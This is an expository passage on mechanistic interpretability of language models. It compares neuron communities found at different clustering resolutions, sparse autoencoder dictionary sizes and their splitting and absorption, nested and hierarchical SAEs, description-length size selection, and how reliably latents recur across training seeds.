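The values of γ are large because the link weights are large. Suppose two neurons each appear in the lists for 1% of ten million texts. By chance they would appear together in about 1,000 texts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together in 9,000, the z-score is about 250. On their own, these two neurons would form a community at γ = 128 but not at γ = 256.

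With only one million texts and the same rates, the z-score would be about 80, and the pair would already separate at γ = 128. The same value of γ can therefore divide the same model differently depending on how much text the researchers used.

A community explains a text if it passes three tests on that text. Two are the tests of necessity and sufficiency from the "an" example, with the same thresholds. The third, layer necessity, requires that the output change by a divergence of at least 0.7 when all the MLP neurons in the tested layers are ablated except the few "always on" ones. Without this test, a community could seem sufficient because its layers don't matter for that text. The tests can cover all of a community's layers or only some of them.

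The communities found this way vary greatly in size. One pair of neurons in a single layer suppresses the word "fraction", nine neurons determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", and 42 neurons contribute to multiplication. Many communities have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, but others extend across about 15 layers. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort the communities found at γ = 256 by function. It classified 42% as completing common phrases and only 3% as concerning grammar, but the grammar communities accounted for 15% of the explained texts.

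In total, the communities explained 10.3% of the new texts. This is a generous count because a community only has to account for one layer's contribution. The share falls to 8.7% if a community must account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer explained 6.7% of the texts.

To see how much of this could be chance, the researchers randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes and layers the same. In a separate run with one million texts, the real communities explained 9.9% and the shuffled ones 2.9%. Some shuffled communities may pass because a single influential neuron is enough.

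The same run also tested other ways to choose the neurons in the first step. Ranking neurons by activation alone, without estimating their effect on the output, gave coverage between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below the shuffled baseline. This fits Lange and colleagues' finding that neurons with similar activity often have different effects.

### What several resolutions add

Shilov and colleagues chose their six settings after trying 14, from γ = 0.25 to γ = 2,048, each double the last. For every possible number of settings, they looked for the combination that explained the most texts:

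| Settings used | Values of γ | Texts explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 5.74% |
| 2 | 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 3 | 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 4 | 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 5 | 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.13% |
| 6 | 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.28% |
| 14 | all | 10.37% |

The best single setting explains little more than half of what all 14 explain together, and it isn't part of the best pair, γ = 128 and γ = 512. No setting alone explains more than 5.74% of texts, so each setting in that pair must explain at least 2.39% that the other misses. If the partition had stayed the same across this range, the second setting would have added nothing. Useful groups therefore exist at different granularities, and an analyst who used a single setting would miss many of them.

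This result is harder to interpret as evidence about the structure of the whole network, because at least three kinds of structure could produce it. The mechanisms could be nested, with large ones appearing at low γ and the smaller ones inside them at high γ. They could also form a single level but differ in how strongly their neurons are linked, so that each would need its own γ. Or the groups could change gradually as γ changes, with different versions passing the tests on different texts.

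The coverage figures are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because they measure only how many texts are explained. Researchers would have to follow individual communities from one setting to the next and check whether they stay the same, split or exchange members.

Pooling also increases the number of candidates, so more will pass by chance. Shilov and colleagues give a shuffled baseline for a pooled collection, but not for each setting. The pooled communities clearly do much better than chance, but we can't tell how much of the rise from 5.74% to 10.28% comes from the extra candidates.

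The flattening at the end of the table is also only weak evidence that the range of useful granularities ends there. Low values of γ produce large communities, and the researchers discarded those with more than 128 neurons, so coarser mechanisms could exist without adding to the total.

Nearly 90% of the texts remain unexplained. Some of the computation behind them may not be concentrated in a few neurons, but the method could also have missed groups that exist. It looks only at the last token of each text, so it can't find a mechanism that reads a number at one position and uses it at another. It also assigns each neuron to exactly one community at each setting, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Pooling communities from different settings allows only some overlap. Shilov and colleagues therefore caution that their coverage is not an upper limit on how much small groups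 of neurons could explain.

### Redundancy inside a community

A community can pass the causal tests without having a unique set of essential members. The group of six neurons that promotes vowels after "an" passed on 20,339 of the texts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". But when Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 of its subsets, several small ones worked almost as well as the whole group.

Like the pair in layers 5 and 14 described earlier, the neurons in layers 5 and 12 come close to being sufficient. They reached a divergence of about 0.2, roughly the threshold for sufficiency, even without the layer 14 neuron, so either pair could count as the mechanism. Removing all three neurons raised the divergence to 2.20.

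The graph helps to explain why such neurons end up together. Neurons that support the same prediction in the same texts will often appear together in the lists of influential neurons, whether they perform successive steps or repeat the same one. Shilov and colleagues expect their communities to include both kinds. Dividing a community whose members perform successive steps would separate different operations, so a finer description would add information. It would add little if the members mostly repeat one another, and the community's exact boundary would then matter less. Communities that pass the same tests may therefore need different granularities.

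### Single neurons as units

Several recent papers argue that individual neurons can serve as units after all. Shilov and colleagues report that, besides the subject–verb circuit described earlier, Arora and colleagues identified groups of neurons that contribute to addition, multilingual antonyms and questions that require several steps of reasoning.

Two other papers come from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Shilov and colleagues did their work. Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) proposes that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are in fact responding to related ones, because each neuron has repeatedly generalised from one pattern to similar ones. In *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (2026), Curt Tigges and colleagues found that computations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B involve relatively few neurons, and that short descriptions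 of neurons can predict when they will be strongly active.

If these findings hold widely, researchers could avoid some of the problems of learned dictionaries and compare results from different studies more easily, because the neurons are the same whatever tool an analyst uses. The evidence is still limited to certain models and behaviours, though, and a description that predicts strong activations may not cover weaker ones, which can also affect the output.

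Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, single neurons would not always be the right parts to divide a network into. The "an" behaviour belongs to a group of neurons rather than to any single one, and the subject–verb circuit exceeds the 128-neuron limit that Shilov and colleagues set for a community.

The neurons that perform arithmetic can be grouped at more than one level. According to Shilov and colleagues, Sheridan Feucht and others identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, including in questions about months and weekdays. These neurons fall into smaller groups that track numbers with different periods, much as the last digit of a number repeats every ten. A single neuron is a reasonable unit for studying one signal, a group with one period for studying one part of the calculation, and the full set of 28 for studying addition as a whole.

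### Larger modules in language models

Other researchers have looked for much larger parts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided all the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into 5, 10, 15 or 20 modules. Their method groups neurons and texts at the same time, so that each module's neurons are highly active on the texts grouped with them. With 10 modules, one covered programming and another writing. With 20, programming split into more specialised modules, such as debugging and software systems, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing.

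Yu and colleagues interpret this as a functional hierarchy. But any method that has to return more modules will divide some of the old ones, and they compared the modules by their labels, without measuring how closely the finer ones fit inside the coarser ones. Their score also strongly penalises very small modules, so it would tend to produce modules of similar size even if the model's mechanisms ranged from two neurons to thousands.

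They also used the average activity of the modules to predict the category of a text, such as mathematics or translation. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 60% with five modules to 82% with 15, then stayed at 82% with 20. About 15 modules are therefore enough for this task, but a task with finer categories might need more.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, built a graph whose nodes were whole blocks of weights in Llama-2 models. They linked two blocks if both were important for question sets that require the same skills, such as planning or working memory. The Louvain algorithm found communities of blocks with distinct mixtures of skills. A similar graph of the skills also had communities, but these did not match the standard categories of cognitive science.

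They then trained the models further on sets of questions, updating only the community of blocks associated with the relevant skills. The weights changed more than when they trained randomly chosen blocks, but accuracy was not clearly better, and training all the blocks worked best. The communities therefore reflect a real statistical pattern linking blocks to the questions they matter for, but this experiment gives little reason to think that each community is a separate mechanism for its skills.

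## Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own parts rather than grouping neurons, and the researcher chooses the number of parts in advance. Each part, called a latent, is a direction in the space of activations, and the full set of latents is called the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually adds latents for things the smaller one missed and replaces some broad latents with several narrower ones. Much of this replacement comes from the SAE's sparsity penalty, so it is not necessarily evidence about how the network organises its concepts. No method has yet identified a single right dictionary size for a language model.

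### The loss and its two settings

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a constant plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

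‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and S is a penalty for using many latents at once. In the simplest version, S is the sum of the activations. The directions then have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input.

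The analyst sets the dictionary's size and sparsity, and both affect granularity. Dictionary size works much like the number of clusters in K-means, except that several latents can be active on the same input.

The effect of sparsity depends on the data. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when one latent for a family of concepts, such as fruit, costs less than separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k members of the family are present at once, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, at right angles to the others. A single family latent adds λ to the loss and leaves a squared error of kα². Separate latents add kλ and leave no error. The family latent is therefore cheaper when

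λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For two fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If only one fruit is present, separate latents give a lower loss however strong the penalty is.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer language model. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger one had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The paper calls this "feature splitting".

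Some splits draw a distinction that researchers want to know about, but others add little. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts.

In feature absorption, a broad latent remains but stops activating on some of the inputs it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) reports a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A researcher who relied on the broad latent to find female names would miss "Lily".

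*A is for Absorption* (2024) identified the problem and measured it using latents for the first letter of a word. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and splitting was more common in sparser ones.

Absorption lowers the loss. Suppose the network represents "Lily" as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for female words and one for that name, each with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct this vector with a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower if the "Lily" latent includes the female-word direction and the broad latent stays inactive.

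### Six latents or nine

Sparsity also favours combining concepts that have no hierarchical relation. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour (red, green or blue) to a direction for the shape (circle, square or triangle). A dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents to reconstruct each input, while a dictionary of nine, one per combination, needs only one.

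Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. If the penalty counts active latents, it is 2λ per input for the six latents and λ for the nine. If it sums activations, and the directions are at right angles, it is 2λ for the six and 1.41λ for the nine. Training will therefore produce the nine whenever the dictionary is large enough to hold them.

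The nine latents contain no information that the six lack, and they hide the fact that the network treats colour and shape separately. No single latent stands for "blue", for instance, so a researcher who wanted to ablate that concept would have to find and remove three latents.

A dictionary of intermediate size can mix the two descriptions. With eight latents, it could replace "blue" with blue circle, blue square and blue triangle and keep the other five. The average number of active latents would be 1.67, lower than with six latents but higher than with nine.

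### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 activations from GPT-2 small to find out how often larger dictionaries add information and how often they rearrange it. The smallest SAE had 768 latents, and the number doubled with each SAE up to 98,304. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Their first technique, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed, and they call it *novel*. If the error rises, the stitched SAE counts the same information twice, and they call the latent a *reconstruction latent*, which can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by their cosine similarity to the closest latent in the smaller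 SAE.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

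The researchers moved in steps from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping in groups of reconstruction latents. Adding latents raised the average number active on each token, while swapping lowered it because the larger SAE expresses the same information with fewer active latents. Some of the new latents resembled several old ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square", because they were compositions rather than splits of a single broad latent.

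### Dividing the latents themselves

The second technique is a meta-SAE, an SAE that reconstructs the latent directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the latent directions of the 49,152-latent SAE. It used about four meta-latents per latent and explained 55% of the variance in those directions.

A latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, Germany, famous people, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In one test, a language model used descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to pick out the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so large dictionaries seem to contain many combinations of concepts that smaller ones represent separately.

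The two techniques challenge different parts of the claim that the latents are canonical units, which are defined as unique, complete and atomic. The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The largest probably is too, since the last doubling in dictionary size still reduced the squared error from 1.21 to 1.14.

The meta-SAE is less direct evidence that latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, because writing a direction as an approximate sum of others doesn't show that the network builds it from those parts. The meta-SAE also left 45% of the variance unexplained, and the researchers had to choose its size and sparsity too.

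The set of latents is not unique across SAE sizes, because reconstruction latents in two dictionaries can carry much the same information arranged differently. These experiments give little reason to doubt uniqueness at a fixed size, since 94% of latents had a close match between SAEs of the same size. However, other studies have found much less agreement between training runs.

No size was best for every practical task either. When Leask and colleagues tried to predict properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from a single latent, the best size varied between datasets. Larger SAEs tended to do worse in tests of whether ablating latents removes one concept without disturbing others, though not every increase in size made the results worse.

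### Why sparse dictionaries split hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proved that splitting follows from the loss itself. The theory concerns an idealised SAE that finds the best activations for every input under a loss that penalises their sum. It gives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet.

The condition for two latents relates the angle θ between their directions to how they activate together. If z is the second latent's activation on an input and m is its average activation, then (z − m)/m has a minimum of −1, because the second latent is sometimes off. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of (z − m)/m on inputs where the *first* latent is off.

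Two independent latents that are rarely active easily meet the condition. When the first is off, the second is sometimes off and sometimes strongly active, so the range runs from −1 to well above 1 and includes every possible value of −cos θ.

Now let the first latent represent dogs and the second labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, and (z − m)/m is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. A dictionary with distinct latents for dogs and labradors is therefore never optimal under this loss.

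Splitting avoids the problem by replacing "dog" with one latent per breed, so that no latent is active only when another is. Absorption avoids it by narrowing "dog" to "dog other than a labrador". Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one new category is everything left over.

Feature splitting is therefore not evidence for or against a hierarchy in the network. A network could have a general direction for base64 and more specific ones for its digits and letters, and an optimal sparse dictionary would still omit the general one. In the example of the nine coloured shapes, "blue" splits into three latents even though colour and shape are independent.

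Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. The 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test form roughly 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words in English was active so widely on French text that it was always active when a latent for "as" or "like" was. So two latents can be separate categories in one dataset and parent and child in another.

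The theory also predicts that splitting has no natural stopping point until each input has its own latent, though inputs that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant term can share one. This is because a single latent aligned with an input can reconstruct it with less total activation than two latents with different directions. Real SAEs are far smaller than this limit. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to an ideal encoder, so they don't predict exactly which splits an SAE will make.

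Some splits may also reflect details of the activations that hardly affect the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2 small's output distribution instead of its activations. An ordinary SAE used about 26,000 latents in total and 69 per token, while an output-trained SAE that preserved the model's performance about equally well used 22,000 in total and 28 per token. Its latents were also less similar to their nearest neighbours, which suggests less splitting. A dictionary's granularity therefore depends on what the SAE is trained to reproduce as well as on its size.

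### Latents that persist at every size

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest evidence that dictionaries do not simply become finer as they grow. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of atomic features, with at most K active at once. Atomic features can be broad or narrow, so the set can include both "food" and "potatoes".

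They proved that a dictionary too small to hold every atom still finds the most common ones, if it allows the right number of active latents. Let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary of size m recovers the atom if p is at least a constant times T(m). If the i-th most common atom's share is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms this guarantee covers grows only as √m.

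Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to test the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. The larger SAEs contained about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. K-means clusters, by contrast, shrank as their number grew.

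Some broad latents disappeared in mid-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones. In one SAE with 512 latents, a latent for words beginning with "a" was active on at least 88% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent was active on only 24% to 39% of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", because narrower latents were active instead. With 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" was active on at least 93% of the words in each of the four groups, and each group also had its own latent.

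A family with one parent and two children shows why. If an SAE has room for only one latent, the best one covers the whole family. If it has room for two, each combines the parent with one child, and neither represents the parent alone. If it has room for three, the parent and both children can each have a latent. Sparsity also matters. The larger SAEs in this experiment were allowed more active latents, and the dip at middle sizes vanished when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many as the largest.

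The two theories use different objectives, which is why this seems to contradict Dorrell's result that a parent and a child can't coexist. Dorrell's loss penalizes every unit of activation, so merging the parent and child always lowers it. A TopK SAE can use up to k latents without penalty, so if k is high enough, merging them doesn't lower its loss.

If these results hold for language models, larger dictionaries would mostly extend smaller ones, and broad and narrow latents would both belong to the network. That would be evidence for particular latents, but not for a particular dictionary size. However, embedding models may differ from the language models in the other experiments, and even in the embedding models about 30% of the directions did not persist.

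The training method also affects whether a larger dictionary has finer latents. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), an ordinary SAE for a small language model kept a very similar latent for plants when its dictionary was four times larger. With the paper's method, ConSDL, the plant latent corresponded to several latents in the larger dictionary, including ones for species, cultivation and flowers.

### Training nested dictionaries together

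Bussmann and colleagues responded to splitting and absorption by training several granularities at once. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and minimises

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone and the sum runs over several values of m. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

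The early latents have to reconstruct every input without the later ones. If an early latent for female words did not activate on "Lily", a later latent could correct the larger reconstructions but not the smallest, so the broad latent has to stay active.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this with an ordinary SAE of the same size, with both using about 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
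|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in an ordinary SAE's directions and 42% in a Matryoshka SAE's, so the Matryoshka latents shared less information. These are large improvements for a small loss of accuracy, though training took about 50% longer. But Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant features.

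The researchers choose the nested sizes, so the method doesn't reveal which granularities the network has. Besides five sizes, they tried three and ten. Three gave better reconstructions but more absorption, while ten gave slightly less absorption but worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents. Drawing the sizes at random during training worked about as well as fixing them. If Gemma had levels at particular sizes, dictionaries that matched them might do noticeably better, but the researchers didn't design the experiments to search for them.

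Other designs try to learn which specific latents belong under which general ones. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into the SAE, with groups of specific latents under each general one. Cao (2026), in *Tree SAE*, showed that unrelated concepts often meet the condition that a child latent is active only when its parent is, so Tree SAEs add a requirement about how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction. *C²R* (2026) keeps the dictionary flat but adds a loss term that encourages consistent use of latents across inputs.

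An independent comparison suggests that such hierarchies are still shallow. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested six types of SAE on models that process images. For most types, they had to reconstruct the hierarchy by checking which latents were active together. Most of the hierarchies had little below their second level. The exception was a type of Matryoshka SAE that nests different numbers of active latents instead of different dictionary sizes, but its lower levels were all similarly specific.

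The design by Muchane and colleagues always gave two levels, but its child latents were often no more specific than their parents. The parents and children in an ordinary TopK SAE, which has no built-in hierarchy, made more sense. Forcing a dictionary to have levels therefore doesn't guarantee that the levels are meaningful.

Grandien and colleagues also found a milder kind of absorption that remained even in the Matryoshka SAEs. The parent stayed active when a child was active, but its activation tended to be weaker when the child's was stronger.

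### Choosing a size by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues select a size with the minimum description length principle, which Peixoto used to choose the number of groups in a graph. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else, and choose the SAE with the shortest code among those whose error is below a set tolerance. If L₀ latents are active out of a dictionary of D, the code needs at most about

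L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits per input, where B is the number of bits for each activation. A larger dictionary can reduce L₀, but it takes more bits to say which latents are active. The formula leaves out the cost of sending the dictionary itself, because this becomes negligible as the amount of data grows.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 active at once and 7 bits per activation, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but their formula gives about 2,006. The SAE has the shortest code with either figure, although the comparison slightly favours it because only the SAE loses information.

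They searched for the best size on the MNIST digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active latents contained fragments of digits, and very large ones contained nearly whole digits. A size in between gave the shortest code, so it is the preferred size by that measure. Its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. They did not run a similar search on a language model.

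Description length also gives a rule for when to split latents. Suppose concepts A and B are each present in 10% of inputs, and we encode each latent separately. Two latents, for A and B, take 0.94 bits per input. Three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, take 0.95 bits if the concepts are independent, so splitting makes the description longer. If the concepts occur together in 8% of inputs, the three latents take only 0.69 bits. A sparsity penalty that counts active latents would be lower with three latents in both cases.

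The criterion can also favour a hierarchy. If animals appear in 10% of inputs and half of them are birds, using separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" takes 0.573 bits. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when an animal is present, takes 0.569 bits. The saving is tiny here, but the hierarchical code is always shorter.

Minimising description length doesn't solve every problem that sparsity causes. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common and the code sends each latent separately, the six latents for colours and shapes take 5.5 bits, while the nine for combinations take 4.5. The code for the six wastes bits because it doesn't use the fact that each input has exactly one colour and one shape. A code that did would take 3.2 bits with either dictionary, and the six would then be better only because their dictionary takes fewer bits to send.

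The selected size also depends on the tolerance. The table applies the formula to Leask and colleagues' eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 7 bits per activation:

| Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 |
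| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

The SAE with 3,072 latents gives the shortest acceptable code at a tolerance of 2, the one with 12,288 at 1.5, and the one with 98,304 at 1.15. Among these eight SAEs, the preferred size therefore varies by a factor of 32 depending only on how much error the analyst accepts. A full search would also vary the sparsity at each size, which might change the order, but the analyst would still have to choose a tolerance.

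## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

The seed is a number that determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different latents, even when the activations and settings are the same. The share of latents that return with another seed ranges from almost none to more than 90%, depending on the type of SAE, its settings and how closely two latents must match to count as the same. Groups of latents seem to return more reliably than single ones, which is some evidence for a coarser unit. But the settings at which most latents return don't necessarily divide the network into the right parts.

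### Matching the latents of two runs

The latents in a dictionary have no meaningful order, so researchers comparing two training runs first have to match up their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They paired latents once by their encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

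A simpler method matches each latent with its nearest counterpart, even if several latents share that counterpart. Suppose latents A₁ and A₂ have similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 to B₁ in the other run, and 0.20 and 0.10 to B₂. The simpler method matches both to B₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because 0.20 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.10. Only A₂ then has a close match. The two methods can give different results when one run splits a latent that the other keeps whole, but in practice they give nearly the same counts.

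The threshold matters more. A similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is unlikely to arise by chance because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries and found no matches at 0.7.

A strict similarity threshold can still miss partial agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million. Matching latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% also had similarities above 0.7.

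Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ablated latents in image models, then separately ablated their partners from another seed. If δ is the change in the model's output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In the setting with the lowest share, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed. Counts based on cosine similarity can therefore overstate how many latents do the same job in both runs.

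### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the much smaller language model Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in each of the nine SAEs had no match in any of the other eight.

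Many of these unmatched latents were still interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it predicted well when it would activate. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

Agreement fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs that penalise the sum of activations than for TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues used SAEs with this penalty and smaller dictionaries, which helps to explain why they found matches for 94% of latents.

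Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a training objective with many local optima. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They reached an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, after choosing the settings that gave the most agreement. This is compatible with the lower counts, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents returned. The average was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequently active.

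Some of the disagreement comes from how SAEs compute their activations. The method in *Beyond SAEs* optimises the activations separately for each input instead of using an encoder. It reached an average similarity of 0.84 across four language and image models, about 18% higher than the average of six other types of SAE. A low return rate alone is therefore not evidence that the network lacks definite parts.

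### A plane that returns while its axes change

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated the latents that do not return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with a different seed, 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

p = (number of other SAEs that contain a match) / 95,

where a match is a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05. In two comparisons with these settings, 45% and 52% of latents were stable, and 8% and 10% were unstable. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, so the repeatable latents depend on what the model has learned.

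The stable latents also carry most of the information. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Stable latents typically responded to phrases such as "no longer", and unstable ones to fragments of spelling such as "Tro" at the start of a word.

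However, the unstable latents are not just noise, because several latents can together describe the same part of activation space in every run, even if none of them returns individually. The months of the year are a simple example. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) show in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that Mistral-7B represents the months as a ring, and that moving an activation around the ring changes the model's predictions of month names.

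Suppose the twelve months are equally common and lie 30 degrees apart on a circle in a plane. If three latents point towards January, May and September, every month is a positive combination of at most two of them. Latents that point towards March, July and November work equally well, because rotating the circle by 60 degrees turns one set into the other. If two training runs learn different sets, each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, no latent counts as returning, even though both sets span the same plane.

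To detect this, researchers can measure how much of a latent's direction v lies inside a subspace:

‖Pv‖² / ‖v‖²,

where Pv is the projection of v onto the subspace. For the March latent and the plane of the January, May and September latents, this share is 1. Gerasimov and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for GPT-2. Subspaces fitted to the unstable latents of one run also gave a good approximation to the unstable latents of other runs.

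They then tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The 80 features outside the plane returned in nearly every run, while the 20 inside it returned only about a quarter of the time. But the subspace that the SAEs learned for those 20 was much more similar between runs than chance would predict.

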